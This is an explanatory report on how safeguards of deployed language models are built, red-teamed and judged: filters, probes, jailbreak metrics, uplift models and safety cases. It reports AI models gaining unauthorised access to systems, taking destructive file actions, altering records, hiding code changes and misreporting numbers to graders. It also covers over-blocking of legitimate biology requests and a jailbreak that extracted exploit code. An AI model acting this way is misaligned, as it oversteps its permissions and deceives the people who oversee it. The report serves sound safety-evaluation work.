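# Testing the safeguards on deployed language models and reporting their limits to downstream users

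## What safeguards are and who depends on them

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or actions in response to a request. A few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models, and many other companies build products on them. A model that can help a chemist plan an experiment may also be able to help someone make a weapon, so developers add safeguards, which are measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute defines a narrower class, misuse safeguards, as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a system. The wider definition matters because some harm is unintended.

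A downstream user is a company or person that builds on or deploys someone else's model. Downstream users rely on safeguards that they did not build and mostly cannot inspect, yet they may be held responsible for the results. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for their own inputs, their end users' inputs, and the models' outputs.

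### One request, there and back

Take an invented company that sells a study app for nursing students. The app runs on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which the company reaches through Bedrock. A student types a question: what is a prion? (It is a misfolded protein that causes certain fatal brain diseases.)

Account checks come first. The app has the student's login and perhaps a payment card, while the cloud platform and the developer normally deal only with the company's account. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, lists identity checks and location blocking in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), along with the usual ways around them: stolen identities and software that disguises a user's location. Sometimes the check a developer needs does not exist. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable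 5 and the related model Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The app then attaches its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model treats as more trustworthy than the user's words. In this case, the prompt might tell the model to act as a nursing tutor and decline other subjects. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a hardened version that wraps the user's text in explicit markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. This adds little overhead and stops many attacks at the first attempt, but it works only as long as the model keeps following the added instruction while it reads the attacker's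 text. It also doesn't stop people who bypass the app, because anyone with direct access to the model can write their own system prompt. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the safeguard testers Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) list the system prompt among the places where an attacker can plant a false persona.

Next, an input filter checks the request. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into allowed and blocked. Its main weakness, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that a user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. When a classifier on Fable 5 flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model in what Anthropic calls a fallback.

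A request that gets past the filter reaches the model, whose own safeguard is refusal training. In this training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls it the first line of defence but judges it not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this is partly because the training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. An unusual prompt can still bring out that ability, and further training can undo the refusals.

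While the model prepares its answer, the developer can monitor its reasoning and its activations, neither of which the student sees. The reasoning is the working text that many models write before they reply. Timm and colleagues point out that it may show the model going along with a harmful request even when the final answer is in code or another language. The activations are the numbers inside the model as it computes, and a probe is a small classifier that the developer trains on them. Probes are attractive partly because monitors that read text add delay and computation. The study app's makers cannot add a probe, because only whoever runs the model has access to its activations.

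An output filter examines the answer before it goes out. In the layered defence described above, the same model rereads its answer in a fresh context that holds only the answer and an instruction to review it for harm, so it no longer sees the attacker's framing. After the student gets a reply, the only safeguard left is later review, in which software or people search stored traffic for patterns and the developer or platform can suspend an account.

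| Layer | Who controls it | What information it has |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The app for its users; platform and developer for the app's account | Identity, payment, location |
| System prompt | The downstream company | None of its own; it is text that the model reads |
| Input filter | The developer; platform and app can add theirs | The request, sometimes the earlier conversation |
| Refusal training | The developer | Everything in the conversation |
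| Reasoning and activation monitors | The developer, or whoever runs the model | Hidden working text, internal numbers |
| Output filter | The developer; platform and app can add theirs | The answer before release |
| Later review and bans | Developer, platform or customer, depending on the contract | Stored traffic across sessions |

Developers stack these layers hoping that they fail independently. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same requests, 10% still get through. The title finding of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) is some reason to fear this kind of overlap. The number of layers is therefore poor evidence of protection, and somebody has to test them together as well as one by one.

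### Who keeps the records

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough. The company therefore introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 to allow later review. Banks, hospitals and law firms, which handle confidential material, then had to ask who would read it.

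Who stores and reviews customer traffic has changed within months. In June 2026 a company that wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send its prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days with human review; InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) found no alternative setting. By November AWS was storing the traffic itself for up to 30 days without passing it to Anthropic, and AWS staff could review what the classifiers flagged. AWS keeps only the flagged traffic for most OpenAI models on Bedrock. Customers who qualify for Anthropic's new scheme have no data retained until the end of 2026. After that they will be able to hold the data in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems will scan it and send any alerts to the customer's staff.

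The last arrangement solves a privacy problem but makes the downstream company responsible for part of the safeguard. If nobody at the bank reads the alerts, that part is missing. A reviewer at one bank also presumably cannot compare an alert with what happened at another.

### Misuse and accidents

Misuse is harm caused by someone who uses the model with harmful intent. For example, Timm and colleagues cite a case from the public record in which state hackers used a model to carry out cyberattacks. An accident is harm that nobody using the model intended. If the study app gives a wrong drug dose and a student acts on it on the ward, that is an accident. A filter for dangerous requests would not have prevented it, because the request was harmless. Models that act on computers can have accidents of another kind. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had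 gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it responded by changing its alignment and security work.

The two need different tests because a rare failure has different consequences in each. Suppose a safeguard fails on one phrasing in a thousand. An attacker who tries a thousand varied phrasings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, if the attempts are independent), and can then reuse it and share it with others. The average failure rate hardly matters to the attacker, who needs only one phrasing that works. Testing for misuse therefore requires red teaming, in which testers who know the safeguards act as attackers, changing tactics when an attempt fails and keeping what works.

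Accidental failures happen in ordinary use, without anyone trying to cause them. If the app handles 50,000 ordinary conversations a month and one in a thousand fails, the company needs to know which conversations make up those 50 or so failures and how serious they are. To find out, it needs to test a sample of requests like those real users send, including their typing errors and missing details. Testing an agent also requires the kinds of files and permissions it will have at work. An attacker's prompts would be a bad sample for this purpose because they don't represent ordinary use.

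Some incidents belong to both classes. Anthropic describes cyberattacks in which agents act destructively on their own, so a person with bad intent may start an attack that goes further than they planned.

### What a model can do, and what its users can get

A capability test measures what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. For instance, testers might switch off the model's refusals and give it hard virology problems. A safeguard test measures whether a user can get the model to fulfil a harmful request. The AI Security Institute treats the two as separate work, as it explains in its post *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, and results from one are a poor guide to the other. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on attacks against deployed systems, Davies reported that capability benchmark scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack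 (R² = 0.097). Safeguards can differ even when the underlying model is the same, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, of which Mythos has fewer safeguards.

A decision about risk needs both results. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe an argument in which a hypothetical developer first has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then feeds that estimate into a model of uplift, meaning how much the AI improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with the tools they already have. A weak safeguard may be tolerable on a model without dangerous knowledge but may not be on a stronger model.

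The June export controls show what happens when people know that safeguards failed but not how much the failure helps an attacker. They followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, which suggests that the bypass gave an attacker very little. Anthropic ran this comparison itself while its newest product was off the market, so it had an interest in the result, but the comparison was the right one to make.

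### Counting failures in both directions

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The Amazon technique was a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies define "most" differently. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 54 of the 72 test requests in a domain (75%). Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, but gives no numerical threshold. Under the 75% threshold, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold among the leading models that Timm and colleagues tested in July 2026.

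The 75% in that rule is an attack success rate, the share of attempted harmful requests for which an attack obtains the harmful result, under a stated definition of success. It does not measure how safeguards affect legitimate requests. When a safeguard refuses or stops a legitimate request, as it did with the nursing student's question, that is a false block. In June 2026 Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without handing over to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

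An invented example shows why a developer might accept this. A service receives 100,000 legitimate biology requests and 100 harmful ones. Its filter scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which the filter blocks a request.

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Legitimate requests stopped, of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 500 (0.5%) |
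| Strict | 95 | 5,000 (5%) |

The strict setting blocks 15 more harmful requests and 4,500 more legitimate ones, or 300 false blocks for each additional harmful request stopped. Fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful, because harmful requests are so rare. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what those 15 requests could lead to. It probably isn't if they could help someone commit petty fraud, but a developer may well think it is if they could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic judged it worthwhile for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, on the ground that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

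Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better filter can reduce false blocks without letting more harm through. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on rules that described harmless uses in more detail, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If all of that reduction came from legitimate requests, the same improvement would cut the strict filter's false blocks in the example from 5,000 to 750. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it did not publish how many harmful requests the old and new versions miss, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new one misses more. Requests in virology and toxicology still fall back, so professional biologists who make them are still affected.

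In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic tightened its safeguards in June. The classifier it trained to stop the Amazon technique blocks it in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false blocks than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Opus 5, a less capable model.

Both errors therefore need to be measured on the same system with the same settings. The layered-defence study does this by testing four configurations against an attacker who revises each prompt up to ten times, then testing the same four on harmless prompts. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks developers to publish false-positive rates on benign prompts alongside their results on harmful ones. A low attack success rate is easy to achieve if false positives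 aren't reported, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

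## Deciding what the safeguards must prevent and how much protection is enough

An attack success rate of 5% may be tolerable or disastrous, depending on what the successful requests let someone do. A developer needs to decide what is acceptable before testing begins, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a standard that those results meet. In the five-step process that the AI Security Institute recommends, the developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans how to reassess them after release, and finally decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a short template for applying these steps.

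### Writing a requirement that someone can test

The institute suggests that developers start from the rules they already publish for their users. For example, it takes the rule "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" and rewrites it as a requirement that the developer's safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks. It also advises naming the attackers in question and any assumptions.

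Without those additions nobody could test the requirement. "Users" could mean a bored teenager or a state's hacking unit, and "malicious cyber attacks" covers a defaced school website as well as a blackout. An invented version that a tester could work with might read:

> The safeguards must prevent a person working alone from getting useful help from the model with a ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital. This person has little experience of hacking, less than $30,000 and an ordinary paid account, and knows every jailbreak published online. The safeguards fail if a tester with at least those resources finds, in less than a stated time, a jailbreak that gets useful answers to 75% of the test requests.

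The requirement now contains a small threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what skill, access and resources, and by what steps. The actor is a novice, defined by Clymer and colleagues as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. If skilled testers fail to get past the safeguards, novices will probably fail too. The same result is much weaker evidence about a state's hackers, so a developer that worries about them needs a separate requirement. Access matters because similar models can have different safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. The time limit is still blank because it depends on how much damage the developer will accept.

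Naming a single harm lets testers write test requests, but it leaves out every other harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative harm that is unusually easy to get help with, or unusually close to legitimate work. If testers can't get the model to help with that harm, they probably can't get help with harder or more obviously malicious tasks in the same category. The developer has to justify the choice with evidence or expert judgement, because a badly chosen representative would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

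The institute's process covers only misuse. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), an AI safety research institute's response to draft US guidance, pointed out that the draft also covered only misuse and that accidents would need separate guidance. For the nursing app, a requirement about accidents might be that at most one in 2,000 answers to students' real questions about drug doses gives a dose that would harm a patient.

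### Describing the safeguards and collecting evidence

In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards, which the institute sorts by purpose. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, stop someone who already has access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, deny access to people seeking that help. Maintenance safeguards keep the others working as attackers learn. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with two maintenance safeguards. It retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice could pay. The process does not cover protection against theft of the model itself. The developer may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the plan's reviewers.

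The evidence can come from red teaming, a fixed set of harmful requests, or software that automatically searches for weaknesses. The institute wants outsiders to gather this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It also asks for a schedule of repeat tests, because a safeguard that works at release may fail against a jailbreak found a month later.

Finally, the developer writes up the full justification, shows it to relevant outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive parts removed. It is hard to know what would justify deciding that the safeguards are sufficient. According to GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the same problem in two parts: there is no measure of how well safeguards work, and no threshold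 on such a measure for each level of risk. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, try to supply both in their example safety case.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim in this one is that an AI assistant with its safeguards adds no more expected harm than a threshold, T. The developer first sets T by taking a risk level that its safety policy describes in words and converting it into a number, such as deaths or dollars of damage per year. It then has to show that the model could push risk above T only by helping novices follow one particular route to harm, that the risk from this route stays below T, and that the safeguards will remain in place.

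Most of the work goes into estimating the risk along that route. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent it, and each member of a red team tries to get them answered. The developer then plots, for each tester, the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Constant bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds the time a real attacker would have lost to each ban. The testers must be more skilled than novices and want to succeed. Clymer and colleagues would pay bonuses for successful evasion and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer, since a shareholder gains if the model passes.

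A time is not yet a risk. The uplift model that converts one into the other begins with the expected damage in a year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts in a year and D is the damage from each success. The function p(t) gives the chance that someone succeeds after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying before they give up. The integral is therefore the average chance of success among everyone who tries. The developer calculates R for a world without the AI and again for a world with the safeguarded AI, and the difference is the uplift. (The paper's printed formula for the world without AI uses the success curve for an unprotected model. This is evidently a slip, because the paper defines a separate curve for people who have no AI.)

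The red team's result changes the success curve. Let p₁ be the chance of success with an unprotected model and p₂ the chance with a safeguarded one. Someone who makes Q requests a month needs r/Q months to make r requests, plus E(r) months to get them past the safeguards. Then:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

In this model, safeguards delay people but don't change what they eventually learn. Someone who needs two months to find a jailbreak and then uses the model for one month has the same chance of success after three months as they would have had after one month without safeguards.

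### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 200 people a year make a serious attempt at the hospital attack, and that each success causes $5 million of damage. Each month of work adds half a percentage point to a person's chance of success without AI, and two points with an unprotected model. The red team needs two months to find a universal jailbreak, which then works on every later request. Assume also that access to the model doesn't lower anyone's chance of success, since nobody has to use it.

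| People | Give up after | Chance without AI | Chance with unprotected model | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 month | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 3 months | 1.5% | 6% | 2% |
| 20 | 6 months | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Expected successes a year | | 2.1 | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The unprotected model would add 6.3 successful attacks a year, or $31.5 million of damage. With safeguards, it would add 1.3 attacks, or $6.5 million. If the developer has set T at $10 million, the model passes. About three quarters of the remaining uplift comes from the 20 most persistent people, who still get four months of full help from the model after finding the jailbreak.

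The developer can also start with a limit on the added damage and calculate how long the safeguards must hold. To keep the added damage below $10 million, they must hold for about seven weeks before a tester finds a universal jailbreak, a figure missing from the hospital requirement.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change | Added successes a year | Added damage |
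|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | $6.5 million |
| Twice as many attempts | 2.6 | $13 million |
| Twice the damage per success | 1.3 | $13 million |
| Jailbreak takes one month, not two | 2.9 | $14.5 million |
| Unprotected model twice as helpful per month | 4.1 | $20.5 million |
| People persist twice as long | 5.8 | $29 million |

Any one of these changes would make the model fail. Persistence has the largest effect because people only have to find the jailbreak once, so they spend all of the extra time working with the model's full help. But the inputs aren't equally uncertain, so doubling each one isn't a fair comparison. A developer might know the evasion time to within a factor of two, while its estimate of the damage could be ten times too low, and correcting that would raise the answer to $65 million. The red team's work is probably the most expensive part of the exercise, but it doesn't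 measure persistence or damage.

The result can also change after release. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the evasion time drops to almost nothing and the added damage rises towards $31.5 million a year. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer therefore keeps testing during deployment and, within a month of a warning, either repairs the safeguards or restricts access. To check whether a month is soon enough, they simulated a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly fail. With their example values, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to use what they had gained. An attack that takes only days would not give the developer that much time to respond, and they treat that case as an open problem.

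### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows how many people will try to shut down a hospital next year or how long they will persist. A sceptic can fairly object that multiplying a careful red-team measurement by two or three guesses gives a guess that looks more precise than it is. Clymer and colleagues concede much of this, calling their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and admitting that some of its six assumptions are false. For instance, they assume a fixed number of attempts a year, although a helpful model might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. They also assume that an AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.

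Their defence is that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and that a developer can choose cautious values where it is unsure. But if the developer chooses pessimistic values for every input, the estimate will keep producing false alarms and the developer will restrict a useful language model for no good reason.

A better reply is that a stated guess can be checked. A developer that just declares its risk acceptable has also made assumptions about attackers, but nobody else can see them. In the worked example, a critic who thinks 200 attempts is too low can calculate that the decision changes at about 310, and both sides can then look for police records or insurance claims that help show whether the true number is that high. Some comparisons don't depend on the guesses. Cutting the evasion time from two months to one multiplies the added damage by 2.2, because the number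 of attempts and the damage per success cancel out. The model is therefore more reliable for choosing between two safeguards than for deciding whether either is good enough.

This reply is much weaker for rare catastrophes. There have been enough ransomware attacks on hospitals to base estimates on, but there is no comparable record for engineered pandemics, so two experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred without either being proved wrong. A developer could also choose whichever estimate lets its model pass. It can reduce that temptation by publishing the inputs to its estimate before the red team starts, and preferably by having outsiders choose them.

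Some developers may not need the calculation. The AI Security Institute notes that a developer can instead argue that its model is too weak to add much risk even without safeguards, or that society can strengthen its defences, for example by securing critical infrastructure. In the uplift model, better defences reduce either the chance that an attempt to cause harm succeeds or the damage it causes if it does.

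### What developers have committed to

Real frameworks contain few numbers of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Among other things, they looked for "if-then" pairs, which require a model that reaches a stated level of danger to have safeguards that reach a stated level of effectiveness. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores reflect what companies have put in writing, which may differ from what they do.

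Anthropic has since restructured its policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still listed as current in December. The policy is fairly specific about which actors are of concern. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, they are people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, they are well-funded teams that would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The policy is vaguer about how much protection is enough. A developer should make "a strong argument" that these actors will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly".

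Anthropic also recommends that standard to the whole industry, and expects to meet it for known weapons but does not guarantee that it will. It plans to keep its own filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. This minimum can be checked, but it only requires filters as good as the first ones, and attackers have improved since. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that honesty about such constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

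Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and an oversight trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors' models. Outside review is compulsory if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the trust requests one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) structures its argument about harm from a model's own misbehaviour as a safety case, with eight numbered claims. But it expresses likelihoods in words, such as "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so a reader can't add them up or compare them with a threshold.

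OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to use. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the second version, promised stronger requirements for what sufficient minimisation means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that the new text still did not explain how much assurance would be enough, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

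On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the company's model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI has placed at that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its safety framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for training runs, but accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

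Developers can make commitments precise enough that failure would be visible. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The goal had a deadline of January 2027 and a stated test, a report comparing the two sets of findings. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met it in October with an automated system. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal covers how well the company finds jailbreaks but sets no limit on how many are acceptable.

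The law may discourage that kind of precision. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own safety frameworks, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. It is much easier to show that a company has broken a promise of seven weeks' resistance to jailbreaks than a promise to minimise risk sufficiently. The European Union's code of practice may partly offset this incentive to be vague, because signatories' frameworks must meet its criteria. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match the Californian law and the European code.

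## Finding harmful behaviour and accident risks

A requirement names a harm, such as a hospital shutdown or a wrong drug dose, but testers also need to know which behaviours could cause it. Most published tests start from known behaviours. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. It found that 170 (81%) use prompts chosen in advance to check for a known kind of failure, and another 33 search for new examples of a known kind. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers rarely check, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for failures that nobody foresaw.

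### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis comes from industries such as aviation and chemicals, where engineers can't wait for a crash or an explosion to learn what might cause one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is one version that suits software. Its premise is that a system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed, because the parts can pass each other wrong instructions or information.

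Analysts begin by describing the system and listing the losses to avoid. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Then they go through each action, work out when it would be unsafe and look for possible causes. For each cause, they propose a test or a design change.

Suppose the company behind the nursing app lets an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, edit the company's shared files. These include students' exam records and the table of drug doses that the app reads. The company doesn't want to lose the records or teach a student a wrong dose. An employee controls the agent by giving it tasks, and the agent controls the files by reading, writing, moving and deleting them. The agent learns what happened from the messages its tools return, but the employee usually learns this only from the agent's summary.

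Leveson's method gives four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For deleting files, they might look like this:

| Unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't delete something it should | An outdated dose table stays in the folder and the app keeps reading it |
| The agent deletes something it shouldn't | It clears a folder named "old" that holds the only copy of last year's exam records |
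| The agent deletes at the wrong time | It deletes the original records before it has finished copying them |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It removes half of the old doses, meets an error and leaves a table with gaps |

The agent might delete the originals before the copy is complete because the copying tool reports success when copying has only started. It might also delete them to make room if the new folder is full. Or the employee might have asked it to move everything by noon without mentioning that there is no backup.

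To test the first of these causes, the company creates a folder of 1,000 invented records and sets the copy tool to stop after 600 but report success. It asks the agent to move the folder, in the words an employee would use. The testers check the disk, because the agent's summary may be wrong, and count a failure if any record is missing from both folders. They then repeat the test with the tool returning an accurate error message. If the agent loses records only when the message is misleading, the company should fix the tool. If it loses them either way, the company shouldn't let it delete originals unsupervised.

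The company could also keep everything the agent deletes in a recycle folder for 30 days. That protects the records even if nobody foresaw the cause of the deletion, but it doesn't fix the outdated dose table.

The method depends on a complete and accurate diagram of the system. A chemical plant has a limited number of valves, but an agent with a command line and an internet connection has more possible actions than anyone could list. If the analysts wrongly believe the agent is offline, they will leave out everything it could do online. Four incidents in Anthropic's testing began with that mistaken belief.

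A finished analysis may contain hundreds of hazards, which engineers rank by severity and likelihood. AI benchmarks rarely support such a ranking. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a justification for the levels. To estimate likelihood, they suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, and WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

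| Category | Share of harmful requests refused | Share of real queries | Harmful requests answered, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

(The last column follows the paper's formula. The paper's printed results for violence and sexual content don't match its inputs.) The model answers sexual requests about 800 times as often as requests about self-harm, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 percentage points. But one answer that helps someone harm themselves could matter more than thousands of explicit stories, so the company has to judge severity separately. The calculation also assumes that the model refuses real requests at the same rate as those in the benchmark.

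### Open-ended probing by experts

For misuse, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maps the steps between something a model can do and harm in the real world. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two ways that experts in the relevant field then explore the model. In scenario-based probing, they check whether the model can help with each of a set of fairly well-defined steps, such as those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start with a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. Scenarios make it easier to compare models, while a broad goal gives the model more chance to take a route that nobody specified in advance.

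The same approach can find accident risks. A ward pharmacist might spend an afternoon asking the nursing app about children's doses, patients with kidney failure and drugs with similar names. If the app confuses two drugs, testers can turn that error into a hundred test questions about other pairs of names. The pharmacist knows that such mix-ups happen on wards, which the app's programmers may not know.

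Experts are expensive, so the institute usually tests each scenario only once and covers fewer subjects than with automated tests. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, one good answer is weak evidence. Experts also know the right terms, which a novice wouldn't, so the institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. A poor result in one area may not carry over to another, since the institute found that models' performance varied greatly between parts of cybersecurity.

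To save expert time, UK AISI planned to begin with automated tests that take a few days. Worrying results would lead to one or two weeks of partly manual work, and the most serious cases to several weeks of full expert red teaming. This plan only works if the automated tests detect the problems that the later stages would have found. The institute called that an open question.

### Automated behavioural audits

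An automated behavioural audit replaces the expert with another model. An appendix to Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report lists the parts: seed instructions that describe a situation, prompts for the auditor and the judge, and the resulting transcripts. The auditor model plays the user, and the judge model scores the finished conversation.

For the file agent, a person might write a seed such as "ask for help tidying a folder, then mention that some of the records would embarrass your manager". The auditor plays the employee, improvises the conversation, and can press harder if the agent hesitates. Another model can invent the output of the agent's tools, so no real file is at risk. The judge then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception or reckless use of tools. People read the transcripts with the worst scores and turn what they find into repeatable tests. An auditor can hold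 thousands of these conversations in the time a human expert needs for a few.

Good seeds often come from earlier misbehaviour. Anthropic has collected cases of agents altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript, so that evaluators could measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

Where a test starts can greatly change its result. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, lists a failure rate of 0.8% for that model in one test of destructive actions, against 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. The notes give a destructive rate of 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6 when the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response. Both results are useful, but neither measures how often Mythos Preview takes destructive actions in ordinary work.

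Audits test scenarios close to their seeds and can miss misbehaviour that arises in other scenarios. According to Anthropic, its pre-release audits gave no warning of the misbehaviour that became known in July 2026. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one.

Human reviewers can also overrule a correct warning. When peralice, a writer on the forum LessWrong, tested Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, automated graders flagged solutions that looked honest. peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders, but the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

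### Usage data and incident reports

Stored conversations and agents' logs contain things that no tester would think to try, but there are far too many to read. A common solution is to run a filter that needs little compute over everything, have a model review what the filter flags, and send the most serious cases to people.

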